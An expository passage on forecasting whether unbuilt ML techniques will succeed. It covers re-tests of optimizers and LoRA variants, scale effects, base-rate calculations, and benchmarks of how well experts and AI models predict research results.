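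Research on LoRA (low-rank adaptation) shows how common this is. LoRA adapts a trained model with modest computing resources by freezing the original weights and training a small addition to them. Inventors of newer variants have reported gains of up to 40%. Lee, Ko and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Rate Matters*, compared nine variants with plain LoRA on models with 0.6 to 13 billion parameters, tuning the learning rate for each method. The best results of all ten methods were within 1% to 2% of one another. They also checked 64 earlier papers on LoRA variants and found that 46 presented results at a fixed learning rate.

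*A Unified Study of LoRA Variants* (2026) shows how much the choice of learning rate can distort a comparison. At a very low learning rate, one variant solved 64.1% of the GSM8K maths problems and plain LoRA solved 52.8%. At a rate 100 times higher, both methods improved, and the best variant led plain LoRA by only 0.08 percentage points.

The same problem affects the *optimizer*, the rule that turns information about a model's errors into changes to its weights. Most developers have long used one called AdamW, while inventors of newer optimizers have claimed that theirs train a model 1.4 to 2 times as fast. Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, tested ten rivals to AdamW on models with 0.1 to 1.2 billion parameters. On the smaller models, they varied one setting at a time, kept the best value, and repeated the process until nothing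 helped. They then calculated how much data each optimizer saved in reaching the same loss:

speed-up = tokens AdamW needs ÷ tokens the rival needs

No rival optimizer was more than about 1.4 times as fast as AdamW. Changing only the learning rate in a popular recipe for a 100-million-parameter model made AdamW up to twice as fast. Someone who used that recipe as a baseline could have reported a twofold speed-up for a new optimizer that was no better than AdamW with the better learning rate.

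A comparison can also be unfair when both methods get the same settings. Wen's team found that the optimizer Lion worked best with a weight decay (a steady shrinking of the weights) of about 0.6, while AdamW worked best at about 0.1. The Transformer re-tests mostly used one set of settings for every change, so some good techniques may have failed because the settings didn't suit them. Narang's team checked one disappointing design, the Universal Transformer, by trying 25 configurations. Zhao and colleagues report that 23 of them still did worse than the baseline, which is reassuring but covers only one design.

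### Gains that vanish at larger scale

Wen's team also found that the speed-ups shrank as models grew. The best optimizers, Muon and SOAP, adjust all the weights in a layer jointly, while AdamW adjusts each one separately. Muon and SOAP were 1.3 to 1.4 times as fast as AdamW on the smallest models but only about 1.1 times as fast at 1.2 billion parameters. At that size, Muon averaged 67.0% on ordinary language tests, compared with 67.2% for AdamW. The researchers extended the trend and predicted that Muon would do slightly worse than AdamW at 7 billion parameters.

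Three months later Qiu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales*, offered another explanation. The best learning rate and weight decay change with model size, and a thorough search at every size takes too much compute, so researchers use rules to predict the best values. Muon and SOAP stayed about 1.4 times as fast as AdamW from 190 million to 1.4 billion parameters when the rules were well chosen, but the advantage quickly disappeared when they were not.

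A small mistake in the settings can do this because loss falls very slowly as computing power grows. If loss is proportional to C^(−0.05), where C is the amount of computing, then:

relative change in computing ≈ relative change in loss ÷ 0.05

A 2% difference in loss therefore corresponds to about a 40% difference in compute, as large as the whole advantage of a method that is 1.4 times as fast.

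In July 2026, Khona, Vavre and colleagues at NVIDIA reported a much larger test in *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond*, training models with up to 72 billion parameters on trillions of tokens. Muon and SOAP consistently reached a lower loss than AdamW, so the advantage that was predicted to disappear at 7 billion parameters persisted in these runs. But SOAP had to be fixed first, because the standard version adjusted the weights using slightly outdated information, which made training unstable. A 621-million-parameter model recovered from the instability, but training failed at 8 billion parameters. Anyone re-testing the published code at that size would have counted SOAP as a failure, although a fairly small fix made it competitive with Muon.

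NVIDIA's results leave the size of Muon's advantage over AdamW uncertain. The researchers used a formula to carry learning rates over from one optimizer to another instead of tuning them separately for each. Scores on practical tests were also mixed. On the 72-billion-parameter model, Muon averaged 63.5% on coding and AdamW 59.0%, but AdamW led 84.0% to 80.8% on maths.

More data does not seem to remove Muon's advantage over AdamW. *Optimizer Memory Schedules for Outscaling the Overtraining Axis* (2026) reports that AdamW needed 1.4 to 1.7 times as many tokens as Muon over most of the range tested, even as the amount of data per parameter grew. But saving tokens doesn't always save time. In small experiments on a single accelerator chip, *When Does Muon Actually Win?* (2026) found that AdamW trained language models faster, because Muon's calculations took more than half of the training time.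 More efficient code could change that result. A forecast should therefore state whether a gain means fewer tokens, less time, lower cost or better answers.

### Methods that look worse when small

The opposite error is to reject a technique because it does little for small models. The history of language models suggests that this could be a serious mistake. By one estimate, better methods made training 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) tries to trace that gain to particular innovations. The researchers swapped individual components in small models, and most improved efficiency less than twofold. The innovations also overlapped, so together they gave a gain of only 7.9 times, rather than the 21.7 times predicted by multiplying their separate gains.

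The researchers then trained Transformers and LSTMs, an older network design for text, at several sizes. The Transformer was 7.9 times as efficient at an easy target and 29 times as efficient at a harder one that took more computing. They extended these trends to the amount of computing that a typical notable model used in 2023 and added estimates for other innovations, which gave a total gain of 3,360 times. The switch from LSTMs to an early form of Transformer accounted for 352 times, and a better balance between model size and training data for another 3.7. Because gains multiply, the researchers compared them on a logarithmic scale:

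log(352 × 3.7) ÷ log(3,360) ≈ 88%

Two innovations therefore produced most of the reconstructed progress, and the value of both depended on scale. The total is much less certain, because the estimate for 2023 depends on a long extrapolation from experiments whose largest Transformer had 29 million parameters. The two innovations still accounted for more than half of the total when the difference between the trends was 25% larger or smaller.

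*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) suggests another reason for the pattern. Researchers may have developed methods that suit large models because companies were building ever larger ones. If so, the history partly reflects what people chose to work on and is weaker evidence that important ideas must depend on scale.

A re-test can wrongly reject a technique because of how it was implemented, as well as because the models were too small. Hyper-connections add extra channels between a network's layers. In the re-test by Zhao and colleagues, the technique lowered accuracy by 2 points at 1.2 billion parameters, and training broke down at 3 billion. But the re-test used a simplified version of the design, which may have caused the failure.

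Short training runs can mislead in the same way as small models. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours (hours of work by one graphics processor) comparing ways to train models on maths problems. They described each run with this curve:

success rate = R₀ + (A − R₀) ÷ (1 + (C_mid ÷ C)^B)

R₀ is the starting success rate, A is the ceiling the curve approaches, and C is the computing used so far. C_mid is the computing needed for half of the possible gain, and B controls how steeply the curve rises.

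Suppose two recipes both start at 20% and have a B of 1. The first has a ceiling of 50% and reaches half its gain after 1,000 GPU-hours. The second has a ceiling of 60% but takes 3,000 GPU-hours to reach half its gain. After 1,000 GPU-hours, the first leads by 35% to 30%. They are level at 5,000, and by 20,000 the second leads by 55% to 49%. These figures are invented, but Khatri's team saw real reversals like this. For example, smaller batches of problems did better early on but worse later.

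In the first round of experiments, the formula for turning rewards into weight changes affected the ceiling. More precise arithmetic in the model's last layer raised it from 52% to 61%, and longer solutions, larger batches and larger models also raised it. The method of scaling the advantages mostly affected the speed.

The researchers then combined the best choices and reversed each one in turn. Most of these runs reached nearly the same ceiling and differed mainly in speed. Even the arithmetic fix made little difference to the 8-billion-parameter model once the rest of the recipe was good, although it still helped a larger model. A technique that greatly improves a weak recipe may therefore add little to a leading laboratory's stronger one.

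These curves are also more useful to forecasters than a single early score. In the largest run, a curve fitted to the first 50,000 GPU-hours closely predicted the result at 100,000. That is only a twofold extrapolation, though, and the method worked best for recipes that trained stably.

### Failures nobody publishes

Re-tests usually begin with published techniques, and inventors mostly publish techniques that seemed to work. Ideas that failed in the first week are therefore usually missing from re-tests. The success rate among published techniques is probably higher than the rate among all ideas that once seemed plausible.

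Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025), in *The Ideation-Execution Gap*, avoided part of this problem by assigning ideas to researchers at random. They recruited 43 researchers to carry out 19 ideas from human experts and 24 from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024. Participants could choose a broad topic but not the idea within it. Each spent about 100 hours on average and wrote up the results whether or not the idea worked. Expert reviewers then scored the projects without knowing where the ideas came from.

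| Average score out of 10 | Before the work | After the work |
|---|---|---|
| Human ideas, effectiveness | 4.8 | 4.8 |
| AI ideas, effectiveness | 6.0 | 4.1 |
| Human ideas, overall | 4.6 | 4.0 |
| AI ideas, overall | 5.4 | 3.4 |

Reviewers were far too optimistic about the AI ideas, though these came from a 2024 model and are weak evidence about the ideas of current models. Their average effectiveness score for the human ideas was about right. But the scores before and after the work were only weakly correlated in most cases, so reviewers could not reliably tell which ideas would do well. A good description should therefore change a forecaster's estimate very little.

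The experiment doesn't give a success rate, because the researchers set no score at which an idea counted as working. It also covered projects that one person could finish in three months. Another 23 people started but did not finish. Only one of them stopped because of the idea itself, so hidden failures probably didn't distort the results much.

Even if most ideas fail, a large search can find a good one. *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research* (2026) describes a system that automatically codes and tests ideas from language models, then uses the results to suggest new ones. Within ten rounds, it found a training method that scored 69.4%, compared with 48.0% for its GRPO baseline. If 2% of ideas work and a laboratory tests 100 unrelated ones, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.98^100, or 87%. But the best of many results is usually partly due to luck, so it still needs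 a re-test.

### From re-tests to a starting probability

Suppose a team publishes a new way to connect a network's layers and reports that it trains a 300-million-parameter model 1.5 times as fast as a baseline whose settings the team copied from an older paper. A forecaster wants to estimate the chance that the technique will train a leading laboratory's model at least 1.1 times as fast as a well-tuned baseline.

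The first step is to count the techniques that passed recent re-tests. The strict count includes only Softpick, Muon and SOAP. The generous count includes all seven Transformer changes that beat the baseline at 3 billion parameters, and two more optimizers, Kron and Scion, that did well on small models.

| Re-test | Techniques | Passed, strict count | Passed, generous count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues: Transformer changes | 19 | 1 | 7 |
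| Wen and colleagues: optimizers | 10 | 2 | 4 |
| Lee and colleagues: LoRA variants | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| *DataFlex-RL*: choice of practice problems | 11 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 49 | 3 (6%) | 11 (22%) |

A pass rate of 12% is a reasonable middle value. The second step corrects it for scale:

starting probability = r × s + (1 − r) × f

r is the chance that the technique passes a re-test, s is the chance that its gain then lasts at a leading laboratory's scale, and f is the chance that a technique works at that scale despite failing the re-test. Of the eight promising Transformer changes that Zhao's team tried at 3 billion parameters, seven kept their gains. Leading models are much larger, so a sensible guess for s is lower, at 75%. There is hardly any evidence about f, because few people spend money scaling up a technique that has just failed. With r at 12% and f at 2%, the starting probability is 0.12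 × 0.75 + 0.88 × 0.02, or about 11%.

If the team had proposed the technique but had no results, the estimate should be lower. Suppose an idea that works is three times as likely to produce a published success as one that doesn't. Without that evidence, the odds are a third as high, and the probability falls from 11% to about 4%.

| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passes a re-test (r) | 6% | 12% | 22% |
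| Gain lasts at large scale (s) | 50% | 75% | 100% |
| Fails the re-test but works at large scale (f) | 0% | 2% | 5% |
| **Starting probability with a published success** | **3%** | **11%** | **26%** |
| How many times likelier a working idea is to produce a published success | 5 | 3 | 1.5 |
| **Starting probability for an untested proposal** | **1%** | **4%** | **19%** |

Only the first row comes from counting, and that count is weaker evidence than 49 independent results would be. The techniques belong to four families, and members of a family tend to succeed or fail together. If the correlation within each family were 0.3, the 49 results would provide about as much information as ten independent ones. One success in ten independent trials is compatible with a true rate anywhere from under 1% to about 45%. The researchers also did not choose the techniques at random.

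A forecaster can narrow the range by using only the family closest to the new technique, but that leaves very few cases. None of the 11 refinements in *DataFlex-RL* passed, yet the next one could still work. A standard correction adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure, which gives 1 in 13, or about 8%. The estimate should rise if the technique's inventors tuned the baseline properly, tested several model sizes and saw the gain hold steady, and it should rise further if an independent team repeated the result. It should fall if the technique still lacks a prerequisite and the forecast has an early deadline.

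The hardest part is deciding whether the new technique belongs with these 49, which are mostly refinements of methods that already worked. In 2022, a forecaster could have treated reinforcement learning on reasoning as another way to fine-tune a model, which would have justified a starting probability of around 10%. If they had seen it as a new kind of training instead, they would have had no comparable list to base an estimate on.

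## Using experts and AI models to predict results

A base rate gives every technique in a family the same chance of working. Someone who reads the proposal might predict more accurately, and so might a language model trained on much of the field's literature. Researchers began testing this seriously in 2025. In the main direct test, experts did no better than guessing, while AI models predict the results of small experiments with modest but useful accuracy. None of the tests covers a technique that needs a scale nobody has tried or a prerequisite that doesn't exist yet.

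### Experts and models on the same pairs

*Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (Wen, Si and colleagues, 2025) introduced the first benchmark for the task. It uses pairs of competing methods, such as two ways of tricking a chatbot into breaking its rules. Both methods in a pair come from the same conference paper, so their results are reasonably comparable. The predictor reads a description of each method, with the results removed, and has to pick the one that won on more of the paper's tests. The researchers dropped ties and pairs with fewer than three tests, which left 6,000 pairs for training a model and 1,585 for testing it. Every pair in the testing set includes at least one method that appeared after June 2024, when the training data of their main model, GPT-4.1, ended.

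They then recruited 25 researchers in natural language processing, five for each of five topics, to judge 45 of the test pairs. These experts had written 18.6 papers on average and spent about nine minutes on each prediction. A majority vote of the five picked the winner in 22 of the 45 pairs, or 48.9%. Using only the best expert on each topic raised this to 60.0%, but the team chose those experts by their scores on these same pairs, which nobody could do in advance.

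Individual experts agreed with the majority 75.1% of the time. That sounds like a field with a settled view, but each expert's own vote counts towards the majority. Five people tossing coins would split 5–0 in 1/16 of cases, 4–1 in 5/16 and 3–2 in 10/16, so on average they would agree with their own majority this often:

(1/16 × 100%) + (5/16 × 80%) + (10/16 × 60%) ≈ 69%

The experts' extra six points are probably not luck, so they shared some leanings, but those leanings didn't help them pick the winners. One may have been a preference for complex mathematics, since the experts often picked the more mathematically complex method in cases where it had lost. When several experts agree that a technique will work, a forecaster should therefore raise its probability only a little, which also fits the earlier argument about correlated judgement.

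Without special training, the AI models did no better than the experts. GPT-4.1 scored 51.9% on the full test set, and OpenAI's o1 and o3 scored about the same or slightly higher, even when they could look up related papers. But each model saw every pair twice, with the order swapped, and contradictory answers counted as wrong. Guessing independently each time would have scored 25%, so the models may be slightly better at prediction than their scores suggest.

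GPT-4.1 did much better after training on the 6,000 earlier pairs, scoring 77% on the full test set and 64.4% on the experts' 45 pairs. It beat the experts' majority vote by only seven pairs, and with a sample that small, chance can move a score by about 14 points either way. The 77% score is much stronger evidence that a model can learn to predict results.

The same training raised the accuracy of GPT-3.5, an older model, only from 45.0% to 53.7%, which suggests that the pairs contain no obvious clue to the winner. The researchers also tested whether the newer model relied on shortcuts. Authors usually publish a new method because it beat the old ones, so a model might score well by always choosing the newer idea, but this model was about as accurate when the older idea had won as when the newer one had. Adding the names of famous laboratories to the losing ideas didn't lead it to choose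 them. Across 289 other features, such as whether an idea was more specialised, its accuracy averaged 81.3% when the feature pointed to the winner and 68.5% when it pointed to the loser. The model apparently used such cues somewhat but didn't depend on them.

The hardest check used 33 unpublished comparisons between a new idea and its baseline, taken from the work in which Si and colleagues had researchers carry out ideas that others had proposed. The trained model was right on 21 of them, or 63.6%. It may have a real but weaker skill on new ideas, or it may have been guessing.

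In *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026) showed that a small model can also learn to predict which of two research ideas will do better. They built 11,488 pairs of ideas from public leaderboards, each pair compared on a single benchmark, and trained an 8-billion-parameter model on most of them. Its accuracy rose from below 50% to 77.1%, while GPT-5, without this training, scored 61.1%. A version of the small model that also explained its choices reached 71.35%.

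The main test by Mule and her co-authors is less like forecasting, because the training and test ideas came from the same years, so a model could have learned which kinds of method were winning at the time. Leaderboard entries from different papers may also differ in model size or tuning, which is why Wen's team compared methods only within a paper. However, Mule and her co-authors found that the skill carried over to newer benchmarks outside language and to the pairs that Wen's team built.

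### Direction, size and confidence

In *Can We Predict Before Executing Machine Learning Agents?*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI models could predict which of two finished programs would score higher. AI agents had written 895 programs for 26 machine-learning tasks, some of which can take nine hours to run. For each prediction, a model read two programs and a report on the data. Over 18,438 pairs, DeepSeek-V3.2 was right 61.5% of the time and GPT-5.1 58.8%. Always choosing the more complex program was right 50.8% of the time.

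The written description of the data accounted for much of the models' advantage. On a smaller set of pairs, accuracy was 56.7% with the code alone, 61.3% with the description added, and 56.8% when the description was of the wrong data. The models were right more often when they were more confident. But they handled long lists badly, and they picked the best program from a larger group only 31.1% of the time.

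An accuracy of 61.5% is poor for a single forecast, but it can save a laboratory a lot of work. Zheng and colleagues built an agent that used the predictions to decide which programs were worth running. It converged six times as fast as an agent that ran every program, and its results were 6% better. A laboratory with hundreds of candidates gains from any predictor that beats chance because the errors average out over many predictions, which can't happen when someone is forecasting one technique.

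Forecasters also need to predict how much an idea will help. In *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026) had three AI models propose and carry out 288 changes to programs for eight past data-science competitions. Half the changes were meant to improve the score and half to worsen it. Five AI models then predicted the new score from the task, the current program and the proposed change. One typical change added a second model and averaged the two sets of predictions, which cut the error from 0.432 to 0.361.

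Of the 288 ideas, 269 gave usable results. The researchers measured each change in standard deviations of the changes on that task, so they could compare results across tasks.

| Model | Right direction | R² | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 82% | 0.49 | 0.61 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 78% | 0.41 | 0.57 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 76% | 0.38 | 0.56 |
| GLM-5.3 | 72% | 0.18 | 0.25 |
| Kimi K3 | 69% | 0.13 | 0.21 |

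R² is the share of the variation that predictions and results have in common, so even the best model accounted for only half of it. The models were much better at predicting whether a change would help than how much. R² also varied greatly by task. For Opus 5.5, it was 0.94 for predictions about detecting toxic comments and 0.39 for predictions about identifying dog breeds.

The slope shows how far predictions rose as the actual changes grew. For Opus 5.5 it was 0.61, so a change that actually improved the score by two standard deviations had an average prediction of about 1.2. Bansal and colleagues conclude that all five models underestimate large effects. It would be a mistake, however, to respond by scaling their predictions up. A forecaster has the prediction and wants to know the result, which means running the comparison in the other direction:

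average actual change per unit of predicted change = R² ÷ slope = 0.49 ÷ 0.61 ≈ 0.8

When Opus 5.5 predicted a gain of one standard deviation, the actual gain therefore averaged about 0.8 standard deviations. For the other four models, it averaged between 0.6 and 0.75. The two findings are compatible because an imperfect predictor misses many of the largest effects and predicts some large effects that don't occur. If anything, the models' predicted effect sizes need shrinking.

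Forecasting an unbuilt technique usually means giving a probability, and *rTaste* tested that directly. For each of the 415 experiments that its six AI models proposed, the proposing model set a threshold and stated the chance that the result would pass it. Other models then ran the experiments. The usual way to mark such forecasts is the Brier score:

Brier score = average of (stated probability − outcome)²

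The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 70% scores 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it doesn't, and somebody who always says 50% scores 0.25.

The experiments that ran passed about 37% of their thresholds. The models that proposed the experiments scored 0.192 when forecasting their own, compared with 0.240 for a forecaster that used only the success rate from the other papers. They had searched the literature and read the code, but did not do measurably better than a fresh copy of the same model that saw only the paper and the proposals. The average of all six models' probabilities scored 0.179, the same as the best single model, GPT-6 Astra, and using the average doesn't require knowing in advance which model will be best.

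The models were worse at choosing which experiments to run. Each model ranked its five proposals, and its top choice was the one the judges later valued most in 38% of cases, compared with 20% for a random pick. Choosing the proposal the model had written down first worked about as well as using its ranking. No human experts took part, so the study can't show whether people would have done better.

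### Forecasting a run that has already started

A forecaster sometimes has early results to go on. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again*, tested how far these help, using 682 real training runs. (This team is also separate from the one that tested Transformer changes.) A model saw the first 20% of a run, with its settings and code, and predicted the rest. The researchers compared its error with that of simply repeating the last value seen:

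skill = 1 − (model's error ÷ error from repeating the last value)

On smooth curves of training loss, the best language model had a skill of 0.66 and the best curve-fitting program 0.62, so knowing about the experiment added little. On the noisier reward curves from reinforcement learning, the figures were 0.43 and 0.13. On runs that members of the public had uploaded, often with sparse records, the best model fell to 0.31. Nothing the researchers tried reliably identified runs that would fail. Rewards and failures, which a forecaster following a new training method would care about most, were the hardest to predict.

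Showing models data from similar runs improved their predictions far more than letting them work as agents. GPT-5.6 Sol's error in predicting loss curves fell by 39% when it was also given the complete curves of three related runs. Agents had a programming environment and sometimes a literature search. Running them cost 2 to 18 times as much as asking a single question and changed the skill by at most 0.11.

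The team trained a small language model 72 times, and in half of the runs a code change froze part of the network after the observed period. Given a description of the change, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 both correctly predicted which run would end better in all 36 matched pairs. Choosing whichever run was ahead at that point was right in 46% of pairs. GPT-5.6 Sol also estimated that the change would raise the loss by 0.098, and the actual increase was 0.116. But all 36 pairs test the same code change with different settings and random starting points, so the result is closer to one successful prediction than to 36 independent ones. Claude Opus 5 was right on 73% of 33 pairs that differed in how the learning rate fell at the end of training.

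### TasteVal's measure of research skill

Good researchers are also good at deciding what to try next after each result. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) measured this ability, which they call experimental research taste. In each of eight tasks, such as choosing training data for a small language model, the AI model under test designs experiments and draws conclusions from the results. A separate AI programmer, the same one every time, writes and runs the code. Each attempt gets 40 hours on one graphics processor. Jaffe and Sherburn also recruited 24 human experts to work under the same rules, at least two on each task, and used the best human attempt as the standard.

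Their main measure is the *compute multiplier*:

compute multiplier = processor hours the expert needs ÷ processor hours the model needs to reach the same score

If the expert takes 40 hours to reach a score and the model reaches it in 20, the multiplier is 2. If the model takes 40 hours to reach a score the expert reached in 10, the multiplier is 0.25. The published figure is an average over many attempts. Because the experiments run one after another, a multiplier of 2 means getting the same result in half the time on the same machine. It doesn't mean a laboratory could get the same result in the same time with half as many machines.

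The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, had a multiplier of 2.3, with a 95% interval from 1.15 to 4.37. It probably beats the best of a few experts on these tasks, but the margin could be anywhere from tiny to fourfold. An average attempt cost $282, compared with $9,123 for a human expert. GPT-4, from 2023, had a multiplier of 0.03. From then until December 2025, the leading models' multiplier doubled about every 14 months. Since then it has doubled about every 3.0 months (interval 1.7 to 5.0).

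The quality of the final result hasn't accelerated in the same way. It doubled every 14.6 months over the whole period, measured against the expert's final score, with no clear break in the trend. So recent models reach a given result much sooner, but the best result they can reach is improving at about the old rate. The faster trend is probably the better guide for techniques that need many rounds of routine tuning, though the slower one may be better for techniques that nobody can yet get to work at all.

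Jaffe and Sherburn also tested prediction separately by giving models the descriptions of 1,173 experiments from the main study, along with earlier results from the same attempts, and asking for the next score. They divided each error by the average change between earlier scores, so an error of 1 is as large as a typical change. Predicting no change from the last score gave an average error of 0.608. Even a perfect predictor would have an average error of at least 0.211, because repeating the same experiment gives slightly different results. The best models have closed about half the gap between these two errors. Their error has fallen by only about 0.05 a year, and if that trend continues, they will close 90% of the gap around October 2030.

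AI models have improved much faster at experimenting efficiently than at predicting results. This is possible because a model can recover from a bad guess by running another experiment. A forecaster who asks a model about an unbuilt technique is relying on its ability to predict, which has improved more slowly.

The tasks are also tidier than real research because each has a clear score that comes back within minutes. When the researchers hid the scoring from Claude Opus 5.0 on four tasks, its multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, although four tasks are too few to be sure of the drop. None of the 540 final model submissions they checked contained a component that was new to the literature. None of the human experts' submissions did either, so the tasks apparently don't require one.

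#### What happens when the result goes into a forecast

The *AI Futures Model* is a simulation, made by the AI Futures Project, of how quickly AI might speed up its own development. One of its inputs is how fast research taste improves as models become more capable. Until now, experts have estimated this by judgement. Jaffe and Sherburn used their measurement instead. They expressed capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, and found that the multiplier had doubled every 4.6 index points since December 2025. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the simulation's creators, had assumed it would double about every 8 points.

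| Output of the AI Futures Model | Kokotajlo's assumption | TasteVal's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that better taste alone makes AI progress keep accelerating | 51% | 88% |
| Median date of superintelligence | mid-2030 | late 2028 |
| Chance of superintelligence before 2030 | 46% | 69% |

Jaffe and Sherburn call this a naive extrapolation, not a forecast. It assumes that the recent trend will continue, that experiments on one processor represent work at the leading laboratories, and that models are improving as fast at choosing problems as at experiments. TasteVal doesn't measure how well models choose problems. The 95% interval for the 4.6 points also runs from 3.1 to 8.8, which includes the value of 8 that the new estimate replaced. The measurement is a good reason to move partway towards the earlier dates, but not to adopt them.

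In the economic model from *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, TasteVal's trend would make algorithmic progress self-sustaining over most of the plausible range if AI directs every experiment and laboratories spend nothing on human researchers. If a third of research spending still goes to people, progress is self-sustaining only in the upper half of that range. It is not self-sustaining at all once experiments take more than about 30% of the budget.

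### Agreement with experts is a different test

Some questions, such as whether an AI safety research proposal is worth funding, have no result to check an answer against. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) so scored models on whether they shared the preferences of experienced safety researchers. An AI model wrote the proposals, and the researchers rated them, discussed their disagreements in pairs, and revised their ratings. The benchmark keeps only the 92 pairs of proposals whose ratings were far apart and came from researchers who felt strongly confident. *TASTE* estimates that another researcher would agree with these preferences 77% of the time.

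The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researchers on 60% of pairs. Baig, Joren and Benton report a range of about 41% to 60% for leading models. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although both were among the leading models on general tests of AI agents. With 92 pairs, guessing at random would usually give a score between 40% and 60%, so most of these results are hard to distinguish from guessing. Still, progress on other benchmarks doesn't seem to have carried over to this one.

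A reader in the online discussion of *TASTE* asked whether the comparison was fair, since the researchers could discuss and revise their judgements and the models apparently couldn't. Discussion, together with the filter for confidence, raised estimated agreement from 53% to 68%, and the larger rating gap raised it to 77%. *TASTE* measured agreement against researchers who had taken part in a different conversation, so the increase wasn't just the result of colleagues persuading each other. Some of the original disagreement came from people misreading a proposal.

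But nobody carried out the proposals, so the 77% measures how often researchers agree with one another. It matches the 77% that Wen's team reported only by coincidence, since that figure measures how often a model was right about an experiment. In the experts' 45 pairs, people agreed with their majority about as often, yet the majority was wrong more than half the time. A model that scores poorly on TASTE may be a bad judge of research, or it may disagree with experts where they are mistaken, and the score doesn't show which.

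*IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compared models with researchers by giving six models the literature as of 2025 and checking how closely their more than 90,000 proposals matched what researchers published in 2026. The models matched the broad directions but did much worse on concrete approaches. This kind of score is useful for predicting what people will try, which affects how soon a technique gets a serious attempt. It is much less useful for predicting whether the attempt will succeed.

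### What the tests leave out

Nearly all of these studies compare small variations on known methods and get results within hours or days. The experiments in *rTaste* were limited to 45 minutes on one processor, while TasteVal allowed 40 hours. The competitions that Bansal and colleagues used are standard data science exercises. Predicting in 2022 whether reinforcement learning on reasoning would work was a different problem, because the answer depended on base models that didn't exist yet and on whether a laboratory would commit enough people and computing power.

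DeepMind's experiment from that year shows how a correct prediction can mislead when the question is too narrow. Suppose a forecaster had asked a perfect predictor whether reinforcement learning on final answers would beat imitation of human solutions on grade-school maths. The correct answer was no, by a small margin. After hearing that, the forecaster could easily have lost interest in the technique that later produced o1.

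The pairs also leave out the most common outcome, failure, because every pair has a winner and someone had already got both methods to run. An unbuilt technique may fail before it produces any result to compare, as SOAP's standard version did when training broke down at 8 billion parameters. None of the studies covered here asked predictors to estimate the chance that anyone would get a method working by a certain date.

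Predictions may also become less accurate as the questions become less familiar. Wen's trained model was right on 77% of the published pairs and 63.6% of the unpublished ones, though the second sample is very small. *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again* notes that a forecast about a design nobody has run has to come from understanding the mechanism rather than from memory. The 36 correct answers in that paper suggest that models have some of that understanding, but the change tested was simple and the network was small.

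### How to ask for a prediction

The evidence supports asking whether a method will beat a baseline before asking by how much. A useful question is "Will this method beat a well-tuned GRPO baseline on a 7-billion-parameter model after 1,000 steps?", because it specifies the baseline, scale and amount of training and is close to what the studies tested. The forecaster can then separately consider whether the gain will hold at a leading laboratory's scale, using the estimate from re-tests of how often gains last. If an AI model also predicts the size of the gain, the results from Bansal and colleagues suggest reducing that prediction by 20% to 40%.

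The definition of success needs to be written down beforehand. If a forecaster asks only whether a technique "works", the answers may rest on different definitions of success. In *rTaste*, four proposals tested the same idea, and all the reviewers read all four results as support for it, even though one proposal failed its own test. Three had set the threshold at a difference of 5 percentage points and passed, while the fourth had set it at 8 and failed.

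Predictors also do better when they have the right information. In the study by Bansal's team, the strongest models did worse when they weren't shown the exact code change. In the study of training curves, adding records of related runs helped most. Asking the model to research the question at length helped much less.

A prediction should then move the starting estimate according to how reliable the predictor is. Suppose re-tests give a published technique an 11% chance, or odds of 0.124. A predictor says it will work. If the predictor is equally accurate on ideas that work and ideas that don't, the new odds are:

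new odds = old odds × accuracy ÷ (1 − accuracy)

If an expert who is right 77% of the time predicts that an idea will work, the probability that it works rises from 11% to 29% (odds of 0.41). With an accuracy of 64%, it rises to only 18%, and an expert who does no better than chance leaves it at 11%. Because most ideas fail, even an idea that a good predictor expects to work is more likely to fail than succeed. Nobody has measured how accurate predictions are for techniques that need a new scale, and a figure much above 60% would be hard to defend.

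A second opinion helps only if it is independent. When two predictors with 77% accuracy both say yes, the probability that the technique works is 58% if their errors are unrelated, but only 29%, the same as after one yes, if the second repeats the first. Two versions of one company's model, or two researchers from the same group, are probably closer to repeating each other than to being independent. The forecaster should use models from different companies and collect everyone's written answers before sharing any of them. People can then discuss and revise their answers, since TASTE found that discussion clears up misreadings, but the original answers are worth keeping because they show how much independent support there was.

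The forecaster needs a scored record of the predictor's past predictions to estimate the accuracy used in the formula. The forecaster can also use this record to compare the predictor's Brier score with the score from always giving the base rate. To have an 80% chance of distinguishing a predictor with 77% accuracy from random guessing, a forecaster needs about 25 scored pairs. For a predictor with 64% accuracy, the forecaster needs about 90, twice as many as Wen's experts judged.

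## Turning unbuilt techniques into a dated capability forecast

A *named-technique forecast* predicts that one particular technique will work by some date. Even a good one rarely answers the question most people care about, which is what AI systems will be able to do by then. A *capability forecast* predicts that directly, whatever technique the systems use. For example, the State of AI Report, an annual review of the field, predicts in *AI predictions for 2027* (2026) that an agent that has worked for customers for a month will fail half as often on unfamiliar tasks, without any upgrade to its underlying model. This would come true whether the agent improved by keeping better notes or by using a method that nobody has proposed yet.

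A capability forecast can be confident even when the forecast for each technique that might produce it is uncertain. Several techniques may lead to the same capability, and existing methods may produce it without any of them.

### Many unlikely ideas

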